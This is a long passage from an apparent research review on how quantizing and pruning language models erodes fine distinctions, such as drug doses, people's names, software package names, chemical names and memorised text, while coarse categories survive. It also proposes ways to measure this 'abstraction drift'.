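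The risk is more concrete in *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026), a prototype assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. It runs a 4-bit model offline on an Android phone, and its instructions allow it to name standard drugs and doses. Ren found that the model's size affected answer quality far more than its numerical precision did. On one open-ended medical test, a 30-billion-weight server model scored roughly five times as high as the phone's 4-billion-weight model.

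MAM-AI also searches 87 clinical guidelines for passages relevant to each question. If a passage states the dose, the model can copy it instead of recalling it. Ren reports that answers are specific when the guidelines contain the right passage and vague when they don't. But on average, adding the passages did not improve the small model's answers. Part of the scoring compares each answer with a list of key facts and gives half credit for a partial mention. An answer with the right drug but no dose might therefore earn half credit, depending on how the list divides the facts.

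### Near misses in emergency triage

The clearest sign of near misses in a medical test comes from emergency triage, where staff assign each patient to one of five levels of urgency. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, a 16-bit version of Qwen3-8B chose the right level in 68.9 per cent of cases and a 4-bit version in 43.1 per cent. Weighted agreement fell from 0.90 to 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. This measure counts an error of two levels four times as much as an error of one.

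The 4-bit model kept 62 per cent of its exact accuracy but 81 per cent of its weighted agreement. This suggests that many of its new errors were only one level out, as the hypothesis predicts. However, the two measures use different scales, so this comparison is rougher than one between exact and broad accuracy. A table of assigned and correct levels would show how far off each error was. Even an error of one level could be harmful, since it can determine whether a patient sees a doctor immediately.

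### A prescription reader on a phone

Jayaraman (2026), in *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?*, directly studied errors in drug names and dosing instructions, but in a system that reads them from a photograph. First, text-recognition software turns the photograph into text, and the system rejects the photograph if the software's confidence is too low. A language model then lists the drugs and their instructions. Finally, fixed rules remove or correct entries that the text doesn't support, and the phone shows each remaining drug on a card.

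The test used 49 photographs of 15 invented prescriptions, six typed and nine handwritten by the author. The photographs contained 76 drugs to find, counting each drug once per photograph. Recall is the share of these that the system found, and precision is the share of its cards that named a drug on the prescription. A false drug is a card that named anything else, such as the clinic or a garbled word. A dosing error is a card with the right drug but the wrong number of doses per day or days of treatment.

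| Configuration | Recall | Precision | False drugs | Dosing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system, Gemma 3 270M | 8% | 67% | 1 | 0 |
| Different text-recognition software | 3% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| No rules and no rejection of poor photographs | 8% | 11% | 45 | 2 |
| Only a list of non-drug words as a filter | 8% | 18% | 25 | 2 |
| No penalty for repeating words | 17% | 81% | 1 | 1 |
| Model sees only the lines around each drug | 20% | 94% | 1 | 2 |
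| Larger model, Qwen3-0.6B | 37% | 90% | 3 | 5 |
| Rebuilt system, Qwen2-VL-2B | 67% | 96% | 0 | 3 |

A rule that matched numbers to drugs, rather than the model, caused seven of the eight dosing errors in the three configurations that changed the repetition penalty, the text shown to the model or the model itself. The rule replaced the model's numbers with those it found within 50 characters of the drug's name, a range that could include the next prescription line. It changed atorvastatin from once to twice a day because the metformin line was close by, and cut a course of cetirizine from five days to three because it picked up the number for azithromycin.

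The same rule also corrected some of the model's mistakes. When the model saw only the relevant lines, the rule corrected ten fields and introduced an error in one, but with the larger model it corrected five and introduced errors in five. In the rebuilt system, Jayaraman limited the rule to the drug's own line, which reduced dosing errors from 12 to 3.

Missing drugs were a much more common problem. The original system found none of the 45 handwritten drugs, and for 43 of them the name never reached the model in readable form. Much of this happened because the system cropped sloping lines incorrectly. The rebuilt system, which corrected this fault and used a larger model that could also read the image, found 20 of the 45. On typed prescriptions, recall rose from 19 per cent in the original system to 90 per cent with Qwen3-0.6B and 100 per cent in the rebuilt system.

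Jayaraman compares different models and processing steps but doesn't test any model at more than one precision. All the models were quantized, and the two Qwen models used Q4_K_M. The Gemma file's size implies a little under 9 bits per weight, so Gemma, the smallest model, probably had the highest precision. The results therefore can't show how many errors compression caused.

The scoring would also miss some of the errors that matter most here. It doesn't check the amount of each drug, so reading 500 mg as 50 mg would not count as a dosing error. It also accepts slightly misspelled names to allow for text recognition mistakes, so another drug with a similar name could count as correct if the comparison is loose enough.

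### Outdated values in a prompt

*Compress and Forget* (Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati, 2026) tested three models' recall of information supplied in the prompt, using the same prompts at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Each prompt changes one fact about a person several times, such as their favourite colour, and then asks for the latest value. The facts were either words (mood, favourite colour, favourite animal and occupation) or numbers (temperature, stock price and page count).

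The table gives accuracy on the word questions at the number of values that made the test most informative for each model.

| Model | Values in the prompt | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64 | 81.0% | 80.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 16 | 44.0% | 42.2% | 37.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 8 | 61.8% | 57.6% | 54.0% |

Across all the word questions, the models gave an outdated value in 21.5 per cent of trials at full precision, 23.2 per cent at 8 bits and 24.6 per cent at 4 bits. Outdated values made up at least 99.8 per cent of the errors at every precision. If a person's favourite colour had changed from green to blue, a wrong answer was almost always "green" or an earlier colour.

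At 4 bits, the models kept about 96 per cent of their exact accuracy, and nearly every answer was still in the right category, such as a colour. This meets the definition of abstraction drift. But nearly all the errors at full precision were also sibling errors, meaning wrong values from the right category, so quantization made them more frequent without changing their type. The prompt also makes the right category easy to keep, because all the values it lists for a fact belong to that category. Because the prompt supplies every value, the test shows confusion about which one is current rather than loss of stored knowledge.

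Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati suggest that 4-bit rounding makes words with similar meanings harder to keep apart. The better evidence for this comes from comparing words with numbers. As the number of updates grew, the 4-bit models fell further behind the full-precision ones on words, but their relative performance on numbers improved slightly. If rounding only added general noise, both kinds of question should have become harder. However, words and numbers differ in more than similarity of meaning, and the researchers did not look inside the models to test their explanation.

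A patient's record can contain the same kind of sequence. A doctor might start a patient on 5 mg of a drug, reduce it to 2.5 mg and later raise it to 4 mg. A model that summarises the record could report one of the earlier doses. The patient and drug would be correct, but the wrong dose could still cause harm. This is an inference, because the study did not test medical records.

The comparison is weaker for doses, because quantization did not increase confusion between numbers as updates accumulated. The results for words may apply better when a doctor replaces one drug with another from the same class, because the drug names are words with related meanings. The number of changes also matters. Qwen2.5-7B answered at least 96 per cent of the word questions correctly at every precision with up to 32 values, far more than most prescriptions go through. However, Phi-3.5-mini already did clearly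 worse at 4 bits with eight values.

### No direct test of recall

No published study appears to have asked a model for drug names or doses from memory before and after compression and scored them separately. Much of what such a test needs already exists. Some drug benchmarks have a dosage category. Twagirayezu and Mitra labelled the pharmacology and anaesthesia questions in MedMCQA as "medication_safety", so those questions would be easy to score separately.

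*How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues, 2026) offers a suitable scoring method. It tested 17 models on questions about measurements such as blood pressure in patient records. The scoring program ignores units and treats 5 and 5.0 as equal, but otherwise accepts only the exact number. A test of doses would also have to check the unit, since 5 mg is a thousand times as much as 5 micrograms. Most of the models scored above 85 per cent when they only had to find a value in the record. The study did not test recalling a dose without the record, which could be much harder.

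Singh and colleagues' results for rare words are probably the best guide to drug names, many of which are also rare in ordinary text. They suggest that the main danger is in small models at 2 bits, and that the usual 4-bit files are much safer. Compression could affect doses differently, because many drugs share a few common amounts. A model that has lost a particular dose might still output "10 mg" and sometimes be right, so a test would need to include drugs with unusual doses to show what the model has retained.

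## Named people, chemicals and software packages

Other kinds of names must be as exact as drug names. An accusation against the wrong politician is false even if it gets the party right, and a software installer downloads whatever package is registered under the exact name entered.

### Particular people and characters

Ning, Chen and colleagues tested six language models with 7 to 70 billion weights, in more than 35 compressed versions (*ACE-Compression*, 2026). They measured broad knowledge with C-Eval, a set of 13,948 Chinese multiple-choice questions. The questions cover 52 subjects, from middle school to college and vocational level (*WisdomBot*, 2025). They measured knowledge of particular people with 6,000 questions about 300 real people and fictional characters, which Shen, Li and colleagues wrote in Chinese and translated into English (*RoleEval*, 2023).

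Many of the RoleEval questions need fine distinctions. One asks which event happened before Donald Trump invested in a football team, the New Jersey Generals. The options are selling his airline, buying the Plaza Hotel, completing the Hyatt hotel and winning the presidency. All four are events in Trump's life, so knowing roughly who he is rules out only the last. Ning and colleagues treat RoleEval as a test of obscure knowledge. The details it asks about may be obscure, but its characters are well known and have long encyclopedia entries.

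Ning and colleagues conclude that compressed models keep broad knowledge better than knowledge of people, and that the gap is modest under quantization and wider under pruning. The table shows average retention, calculated from their published scores. It uses the Chinese version of RoleEval because C-Eval is also in Chinese. Both tests have four options per question, so the last two columns subtract the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

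| Compression | C-Eval | RoleEval | C-Eval above guessing | RoleEval above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantization (17 versions) | 97.3% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 89.0% |
| Half the weights removed, anywhere (6 versions) | 81.4% | 77.9% | 69.5% | 55.8% |
| Two of every four weights removed (6 versions) | 61.5% | 61.0% | 38.3% | 24.0% |

The gap is wider under pruning than under quantization only after the correction for guessing. The correction raises it from 2.5 to 6.5 points for quantization and from 2.0 to 14 for the two kinds of pruning together. Llama-3.1-8B shows why the correction matters. With two of every four weights removed, its score fell from 53.2 to 30.2 per cent on C-Eval and from 39.5 to 26.9 per cent on RoleEval. It seems to have kept more of its knowledge of people, since it retained 68 per cent of its original RoleEval score and 57 per cent of its original C-Eval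 score, but its remaining RoleEval score was barely above chance.

RoleEval is also harder than C-Eval. At full precision, the six models averaged 53 per cent on RoleEval and 72 per cent on C-Eval. The difficulty is partly deliberate, since the questions about each character had to be hard enough that GPT-4 got at most 90 per cent of them right and the weaker GPT-3.5 did clearly worse.

Harder questions can lose a larger share of their correct answers even if compression does the same damage everywhere. After correcting for guessing, the full-precision models scored about 62 per cent on C-Eval and 37 per cent on RoleEval. Pruning lowered the C-Eval score to about 33 per cent, which cut the odds of a correct answer, other than by guessing, to about three-tenths of their original value. The same fall in odds would lower the RoleEval score to about 15 per cent, which is 41 per cent of the original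 score. The pruned models kept 40 per cent, so difficulty alone could explain the wider gap between the two tests under pruning. For quantization, the same calculation predicts that the models would keep 93 per cent of their RoleEval score, but they kept 89. The remaining difference of about four points could come from fineness, obscurity or something else.

Another reason for caution is that most of the RoleEval scores are the same to four decimal places with five worked examples as with none. The two sets of scores are therefore unlikely to be independent measurements.

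Ning and colleagues also draw the broader conclusion that "coarse" abilities survive compression better than "fine-grained" ones. This resembles abstraction drift, but part of the evidence for it is a different kind of comparison. In an instruction-following test, the same pruned Llama model kept 64 per cent of its score on individual instructions and 53 per cent of its score for following every instruction in a prompt. The model fails a prompt with several instructions if it misses any one of them, so the second score will usually fall faster even if no instruction is finer than another.

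None of these scores measures how often a compressed model attaches a claim to the wrong person. RoleEval's questions name a person and offer four answers. Only some of them ask who took part in an event or how two characters are related, and Ning and colleagues did not score those questions separately.

Confusing two similar people can do serious harm. Suppose two members of parliament belong to the same party and one has been convicted of fraud. If a model attributes the conviction to the other, a reader who vaguely remembers a scandal in that party has less reason to check the answer than if the model had named a footballer. The innocent person could lose work or their reputation, and an employer who used the model for a background check might never tell them why.

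### Invented software packages

Programmers download packages of ready-made code from public registries with a one-line command. Language models often write these commands, and sometimes they name a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can then publish malicious code under the invented name, and the next person who runs the suggested command will install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

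*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five leading models and found that between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the software packages they named did not exist. Of 2,282 different invented names, 25 had been registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

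In *Secure or Suspect?*, Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether quantization makes models invent package names more often. They asked Qwen coding models of five sizes for commands to install packages for the programming language Go, then repeated the test with the models quantized to 8 and 4 bits. The table gives the share of invented names on tasks drawn from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

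| Weights (billions) | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40.6% | 43.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.5 | 46.2% | 44.2% | 62.9% |
| 7 | 34.0% | 34.1% | 10.2% |
| 14 | 30.5% | 29.2% | 37.1% |

At 8 bits, the rates in the table changed by less than 2.5 points. At 4 bits, the smallest model invented nearly every name it gave, and the rate for a model with 3 billion weights, not shown, rose by 58.8 points. The 7-billion model's rate fell at 4 bits on these tasks, although it did worse on the study's other two sets. Among the real packages this model named, the share with known security flaws also rose, from 12.9 to 19.6 per cent.

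The losses in the small models are much larger than those in most other 4-bit tests. Patodiya, for example, found only small losses at 4 bits in related models with at least 1.5 billion weights. Haque and colleagues' counting method may explain some of the difference. They treated a name as invented if its web address did not respond, but they note that some packages can be downloaded even when this check fails. They also counted any other text that appeared in place of a package name as an invented name.

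Go packages are usually named by web address, often on GitHub. The site is the coarse part of the address, and the owner and repository are the fine part. Haque and colleagues found that the models usually placed Go packages on GitHub but invented the rest of the address, which is close to what abstraction drift predicts. However, their published breakdown, for the 1.5-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, also shows coarser failures. On the Stack Overflow tasks, about half of the invented names were file paths and other strings rather than web addresses. Without the same breakdown at full precision, we can't tell which kind of error quantization added.

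*We Have a Package for You!* (2024), an older and larger study, reports that open models invented 21.7 per cent of the Python and JavaScript packages they named, compared with 5.2 per cent for commercial models. All the open models ran in quantized form, on the assumption that this hardly affects accuracy. Quantization could therefore explain part of the gap, though the open models were also smaller.

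### Do invented names resemble real ones?

The usual measure of resemblance is edit distance, the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one name into another. The results depend on the programming language. In *We Have a Package for You!*, only 13.4 per cent of the invented Python names were within two edits of a real package, and 48.6 per cent were at least six edits away. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) excluded cases where a model had mistaken part of an existing Rust library for a package. Of the remaining cases, 41 per cent were within two edits of a real name and 86 per cent were within five. In a third of the cases, the nearest real name had a hyphen and the invented one did not.

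Invented package names are close in spelling to real ones partly by chance. Any two names of five letters or fewer are within five edits of each other, and the registries are so large that a made-up name is often close to a real one. Of the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented, 54 were one edit from a real package and 81 were within two. Churilov dropped the two-edit measure because it "says little".

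Edit distance also compares only the spelling of names, so it can't show whether an invented package fits the purpose requested. A model asked for a package that reads PDF files might invent a name that clearly refers to PDFs but resembles no real package, or one that differs by a letter from the name of a package for drawing maps. Only the first keeps the category, but edit distance would rate the second as closer to a real name. *We Have a Package for You!* reports that 8.7 per cent of the invented Python names belonged to real JavaScript packages, which is another kind of near miss.

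Checking that a package name exists is not enough protection. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) describes a detector for suspicious package names, tested mainly on an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Half of the names it flagged were already registered. The most common was "pil", which resembles the name programmers use in code for the image package Pillow. A safer check is to compare each suggestion with a list of packages the programmer's organisation has approved.

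### Memorised text

An exact name is a short string that a model has to reproduce without error. Longer strings measure more precisely how such memories fade. In *Bits and Memories*, Sasi (2026) tested the Pythia models, whose training text is public, on a published list of 64-token passages that each model had memorised. Sasi gave the model the first 32 tokens of each passage and counted a success only if it produced the next 32 exactly.

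The table shows the share of memorised passages that survived compression, relative to the full-precision model. General ability is the full-precision model's perplexity on ordinary text divided by the compressed model's, so 100 per cent means no loss.

| Weights | Format | General ability kept | Memorised passages kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 4-bit NF4 | 71% | 39% |
| 410 million | 4-bit NF4 | 58% | 27% |
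| 1 billion | 8-bit | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| 1 billion | 4-bit NF4 | 96% | 72% |
| 1 billion | 4-bit round-to-nearest | 91% | 60% |
| 1 billion | 4-bit FP4 | 91% | 55% |

Sasi concludes that quantization erases memorised text faster than general ability, and the results in every row are consistent with this. But the two columns measure different lengths of text. General ability is an average over single tokens, while a memorised passage fails if any one of 32 tokens is wrong. If the 1-billion model in NF4 had a 1 per cent chance of error at each token, it would complete about 72 per cent of the passages (0.99^32 ≈ 0.72).

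General ability also falls sharply when it is measured on the same scale. That model's perplexity rose from 7.58 to 7.90, which cuts the probability of an average token to 96 per cent of its old value and that of an ordinary 32-token passage to about 27 per cent. This is still not directly comparable with the figure for exact reproduction, which only requires the right token to remain the most likely one. But the calculation does show that a model can fail more often on long exact strings without storing them in a more fragile way. The same arithmetic applies to names that take several tokens to write, such as a package's full address.

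Compressing the 410-million-parameter model to 4 bits reduced the average number of correct tokens before its first mistake from about 28 to 12. Sasi did not measure coarse accuracy, so the study does not show whether the text after that mistake went off the subject or kept the passage's meaning, as it would if the model had swapped one surname for another.

For privacy, the memorised passages that a model keeps after quantization matter more than the ones it loses. These passages can include personal details or copyrighted text, and the 1-billion-parameter model still reproduced more than half of them in every 4-bit format. The exact-match rule also understates the exposure, because a passage with one wrong word may still reveal an address. Some earlier studies reported that quantization makes it harder to tell whether a document was in the training data, but Sasi points out that a model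 reproducing the document is a different and often more serious threat. Sasi also cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which quantization restored knowledge that a model had been trained to forget.

Sasi expects larger models to keep even more of what they memorised. That is plausible, since larger models generally lose less when quantized. But three small models are weak evidence for it, and the middle-sized one kept less than the smallest.

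### Chemical names

Chemical names describe a substance's structure in syllables and numbers. "Meth-" stands for one carbon atom and "eth-" for two, so methanol and ethanol differ by one carbon atom and its two hydrogens. Both are clear, flammable liquids, but ethanol is the alcohol in drinks, while a small amount of methanol can blind or kill a person who swallows it. A model that retained only the fact that the substance was a simple alcohol would still give sound advice about keeping it away from flames, but could give fatal advice to someone who had swallowed it by accident. Propan-1-ol and propan-2-ol contain the same atoms, and the number shows which carbon atom carries the oxygen. Only propan-2-ol is common rubbing alcohol.

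A search found no tests of chemical naming before and after compression. Zhan and colleagues' task of finding chemicals in a text comes closest, but a model can copy the names from that text.

Even uncompressed models often get exact chemical names wrong. *ChemInsight* (2026) reports that models converted common names into systematic ones with 44.5 to 78.8 per cent accuracy. Their accuracy fell to between 29.4 and 56.6 per cent when writing structures in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of letters and symbols. On questions about a compound's properties, models that reason step by step scored about 90 per cent and others about 76. This may mean that models recall a substance's properties better than its exact name, but the questions differ in more than how fine a distinction they require.

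Models vary widely in how often they can give a molecule's systematic name from its SMILES string. In *Chem-R* (2025), GPT-4o gave the exact name for none of the molecules, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 1 per cent, and a specialised model with 8 billion weights for 51 per cent. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025), which used different molecules, o3-mini named about 33 per cent correctly with little reasoning and about 80 per cent with more. If a model scores near zero at full precision, compression can barely lower its score, so a test on small models would have to start from names they already handle correctly.

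Chemical labels and safety data sheets usually give a CAS number, a registry number assigned to one substance, which people can check without relying on a model's memory. The last digit is calculated from the others, so a simple program can catch many copying errors. The program can't catch a sibling error, such as giving methanol's number (67-56-1) for ethanol (64-17-5), because both numbers pass the check. To catch that, a user has to compare the model's number with the one on the bottle.

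## How to measure the loss of fine distinctions

None of the tests of stored knowledge in quantized or pruned language models described so far graded each answer for both the exact item and its category. Researchers could build such a test mostly from existing benchmarks for uncompressed models, which supply questions with correct answers at several levels of detail and estimates of the score expected from guessing at each level.

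### Answers from fine to coarse

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, proposed a way of grading answers called GRANOLA QA. Each question comes with a list of correct answers ordered from fine to coarse. For the place where Fiona Lewis was born, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. For the author of *The Adding Machine*, it is Elmer Rice, an American playwright and a playwright. An answer is accurate if it matches any entry on the list. It also gets a score for informativeness, which depends on the position *i* of the finest entry it matches:

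$$\text{informativeness} = e^{-\lambda(i-1)}$$

The finest answer earns 1, and λ sets how quickly the score falls for coarser ones.

The dataset has 12,452 questions about 16 types of fact, with an average of 2.9 answers each. A language model wrote the coarser answers from short descriptions in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Yona and colleagues checked 124 of the questions by hand and found no false answers, but some answers were trivial, such as "a music label" when the question was which music label represents a singer.

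Uncompressed models seldom give coarse answers by default. Google's PaLM 2-L gave the finest answer to 49.5 per cent of the questions and a correct but coarser one to only 5.6 per cent. Yona and colleagues then sampled several answers to each question and had a model state what they had in common, so that three different birth dates in 1958 became "1958". With this method, counting coarser answers as correct raised accuracy by nearly 20 points. Accuracy on the finest answers fell steeply for less popular subjects, but accuracy levelled off when coarser answers also counted. Uncompressed models therefore seem to store coarse information about many obscure subjects, although Yona and colleagues point out that coarse answers are also easier to guess.

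GRANOLA QA can't detect sibling errors as it stands, because it only compares the words of an answer with the words on its list of accepted answers. A model that names Arthur Miller instead of Elmer Rice matches nothing on the list and scores the same as one that names a footballer. To tell these errors apart, a program would have to look up the wrong answer and find that Miller was also an American playwright.

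*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) does something similar for dates and places. The researchers' software works out the year, decade and century that a full date implies, and the region, country and continent that a city implies. They asked four models when and where well-known people were born and died. Ministral 3 3B got 38.4 per cent of the dates right. When the researchers cut its more detailed answers down to the year, 74.5 per cent were right. More than a third of its answers had the right year but the wrong day or month, the equivalent of a sibling error. These errors also show how many near misses a model can make without compression, which Ellinger and Groh did not study.

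### What guessing earns at each level

In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured the guessing floor at each taxonomic level. Their benchmark, Bio-VQA, includes 100,000 pictures of organisms, which 18 models had to identify at up to eight levels. Half of the pictures show chordates, the phylum that includes all vertebrates, so answering "Chordata" every time scores 50 per cent at the phylum level. Three of the models scored lower than this.

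The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between the floor and a perfect score the models closed.

| Level | Always giving the commonest answer | Average of 18 models | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phylum | 50.0% | 72.5% | 45% |
| Class | 10.0% | 54.5% | 49% |
| Family | 6.0% | 38.2% | 34% |
| Genus | 3.5% | 24.7% | 22% |
| Scientific name | 0.1% | 12.3% | 12% |

After the correction, the models do slightly better at class than at phylum, although their raw accuracy is much higher at phylum. The 50 per cent floor at phylum could also hide most of the damage from compression. If compression lowered a model's accuracy at phylum from 72.5 to 60 per cent, the model would keep 83 per cent of its raw score but only 44 per cent of its margin above the floor (10 of 22.5 points).

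Some ways of guessing can score higher than always giving the most common answer. Rayeed and colleagues acknowledge that a language model that sees the question but not the picture might do so. For questions about people, the name often suggests a country, so a fairer floor would be the accuracy of a program that guesses from the name alone. An error in the floor matters most when the starting score is low, as in the earlier example with invented scores for famous and obscure subjects.

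Open questions at the fine level are hard to answer correctly by guessing, but multiple-choice questions can provide additional information. In Bio-VQA, the models gave the right common name for 3.9 per cent of the pictures without options and for 64.5 per cent when they could choose from four. The wrong options came from the same class, so all four options for a picture of a bird were birds. Asking both kinds of question before and after compression would show whether a model that can no longer produce a name can still pick it out from others in the same class.

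### The drift formula

Suppose compression leaves a fraction *R* of a model's answers unchanged and replaces the rest, chosen at random, with blind guesses. If *A*₀ is the full-precision accuracy and *g* the guessing floor, the compressed model's accuracy is

$$A_c = R A_0 + (1-R)\,g$$

Solving for *R* gives $R = (A_c - g)/(A_0 - g)$, the corrected retention used earlier for famous and obscure subjects.

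Abstraction drift is the difference between this retention at the coarse and fine levels:

$$\text{drift} = R_{\text{coarse}} - R_{\text{fine}}$$

The measure is zero if compression replaces a random share of the answers with guesses, positive if coarse categories survive better than fine distinctions, and negative if fine distinctions survive better.

In a hypothetical test with 1,000 items from five equally common categories, random guessing would score about 20 per cent on categories and practically zero on exact answers.

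| Level | Full precision | Compressed | Floor | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 95% | 92% | 20% | 0.72 / 0.75 = 0.96 |
| Exact answer | 80% | 64% | 0% | 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.80 |

The drift is 0.96 − 0.80 = 0.16. In the next table, each row is a type of answer from the full-precision model, and the columns show how the compressed model answered the same questions.

| Before compression | Exact | Vague | Sibling error | Wrong category | Total |
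|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 620 | 20 | 130 | 30 | 800 |
| Sibling error | 15 | 10 | 110 | 15 | 150 |
| Wrong category | 5 | 0 | 10 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 640 | 30 | 250 | 80 | 1,000 |

Compression made 180 of the full-precision model's 800 exact answers wrong, and 150 of those 180 new answers (83 per cent) were still in the right category. The full-precision model's own 200 errors were in the right category almost as often, in 150 cases (75 per cent). Compression therefore made the model wrong much more often but barely changed the kind of mistake it makes, so the 83 per cent figure is not strong evidence that compression erases fine distinctions in particular.

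The drift score alone can't show this. In the table below, exact accuracy always falls from 80 to 64 per cent, but the distribution of mistakes varies.

| Where the mistakes go | Category accuracy | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of all answers become blind guesses | 80% | 0 |
| Three-quarters of all errors stay in the category, as before compression | 91% | 0.15 |
| The example above | 92% | 0.16 |
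| All the additional errors stay in the category | 95% | 0.20 |

Almost all of the drift in the example would therefore appear in any model that simply made more of its usual mistakes. This is still drift as defined here, and it matters just as much to someone who needs exact answers, but it doesn't show that compression affects fine distinctions in some special way. Shortened image embeddings had the same pattern, since nearly the same share of errors stayed in the right superclass at every length. A report of drift should therefore give the share of errors that were sibling errors before and after compression.

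The number of items limits how precisely a test can measure drift. To estimate the uncertainty, a researcher can draw 1,000 items from the test at random, allowing repeats, recalculate the drift, and do this several thousand times. In the example, the middle 95 per cent of the results would run from about 0.13 to 0.19. With only 100 items, the range would be about 0.06 to 0.26, too wide to tell most rows in the last table apart.

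### Vague answers and sibling errors

A vague answer and a sibling error both keep the category, but only the vague answer is true. Xiang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give an example of a vague answer in *Fine-Grained Post-Training Quantization for Large Vision Language Models*. They showed LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a model that takes pictures and text, a scene on the bow of a ship and asked which classic film it came from. The full-precision model answered "Titanic". A version with 3-bit weights, made with an existing method called MBQ, answered "Film". A sibling error would have been to name another film, such as *The Poseidon Adventure*.

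The answer "film" may not show that the category outlasted the item, because the question already contained the word "film" and the model could have given that answer without recognising anything in the picture. Yona and colleagues would call it trivial, as they do "Earth" for a question about where someone was born. A test of whether the model keeps the category should count only information that the question doesn't supply. Xiang and colleagues chose the example to show that their own method, which kept "Titanic", was better. They don't report how often vague answers occurred, and the MBQ version's average over five benchmarks fell only from 73.4 to 70.4.

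A vague answer doesn't prove that the model has lost the fine distinction either. The model may follow instructions less reliably than before, or stop writing too early. When the same researchers asked whether a motorcycle was moving or stationary, a version with 4-bit weights answered "Motorcycle". A follow-up question such as "Which film?" would separate these cases, because a compressed model that answers "Titanic" still has the name.

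Single scores for partly correct answers tend to blur vague answers and sibling errors together. Rayeed and colleagues give credit for near misses with Wu–Palmer similarity, which measures how far down a tree of categories two answers share a branch:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2 \times \text{depth of the lowest shared category}}{\text{depth of the answer} + \text{depth of the correct answer}}$$

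If kingdom has depth 1, class 3, genus 6 and species 7, then calling a house sparrow a tree sparrow scores 12/14, or 0.86, because the two share a genus, even though the answer is false. Calling it a bird is true but scores only 6/10, or 0.60. A compressed model could therefore raise its score by replacing correct but vague answers with the wrong species.

Ellinger and Groh avoid this by giving every false answer −1, no answer 0, and a true answer a positive score that depends on how much it narrows things down. For a date that is correct to within *w* years, the score is

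$$G = \frac{\ln(1000/w)}{\ln(1000 \times 365)}$$

An answer with the right day scores 1, the right year 0.54 and the right century 0.18. This scoring suits someone deciding whether to trust a model, but it is less useful for measuring drift because a date that is one day out gets the same −1 as one in the wrong century. The simplest solution is to count exact answers, vague answers, sibling errors, wrong categories and refusals separately, and combine them only afterwards.

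Sorting answers into these groups is harder than marking them right or wrong. Ellinger and Groh asked two people which of two answers was more specific, and they agreed on 68 per cent of 200 pairs. The two people then settled their differences, and GPT-6 Luna agreed with their final judgements on 73.5 per cent of the pairs. The same model agreed with a human judge 92.7 per cent of the time on whether an answer was correct. A first test of drift would therefore work best with dates, places and species, because a program can look up their levels of specificity.

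Asking a model the same question repeatedly could reveal a loss of detail before its most common answer changes. Ellinger and Groh asked each question 20 times and looked for the finest level on which at least 16 answers agreed. If 18 of a full-precision model's answers give the same day, while a compressed version's answers spread over several days in the same year, the compressed model's answers no longer agree on the day but still agree on the year. Answers can agree and still be wrong, so researchers also have to check each agreed date against the real one.

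### Comparing answers one by one

Accuracy can stay steady while many individual answers change, as the lost and new answers on PopQA showed. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, found the same in a test of social bias. They made five quantized versions of each of ten models and compared every answer with the original model's answer to the same question. In one set of conversations, 21 per cent of the responses switched between biased and unbiased even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. The true figure may be lower, because an AI judge classified those responses and it overcounted changes in some similar sets. In two sets with fixed answer options, which needed no judge, 13 to 14 per cent of the answers changed.

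The changes did not cancel out within every group. Biased responses about men rose by 18.6 per cent in one quantized model, and biased responses about short people fell by 14.1 per cent in another. Similarly, an average over all drugs or all species could hide a serious loss in one group.

Comparing item by item also gives a more sensitive test of whether compression had any effect. Hua and colleagues pair each answer with its counterpart and randomly swap the "before" and "after" labels within pairs. If compression had no effect, the swapping would make no difference, so a real change in the average should be larger than nearly all of the changes in 1,000 such shuffles. Because they ran many tests, they also corrected for results that would look significant by chance, which reduced the share of significant changes from 17.8 to 11.4 per cent. For drift, shuffling tests only whether the model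 changed at all. The resampling described above is better for checking whether coarse and fine answers changed by different amounts.

If a model writes out its reasoning, a test should also record whether the correct answer appeared there, or ask for an immediate answer as well. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model on 500 mathematics problems. Rounding the model's weights to 3 bits reduced its accuracy from 85.6 to 47.0 per cent and made its reasoning more than four times as long. In 139 of the 265 failures, the quantized model had reached the right answer in its reasoning but then expressed doubt about it or moved on. At full precision, this happened in 19 of 72 failures. Making words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less likely recovered some of the lost accuracy. A model that correctly considers "robin"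 in its reasoning but answers "canary" may likewise still have the right name stored.

### Controls for rarity and difficulty

Even a large drift score wouldn't show that fineness caused the drift, because fine questions often have rarer and less certain answers. Rarity is easier to control than uncertainty. The questions below vary fineness and rarity separately, and each has two options, so random guessing would average 50 per cent.

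| Question | Familiar animal | Rare animal |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Is a robin a bird or a fish? | Is a coelacanth a fish or a mammal? |
| Fine | Is this a robin or a canary? | Is this a West Indian Ocean coelacanth or an Indonesian one? |

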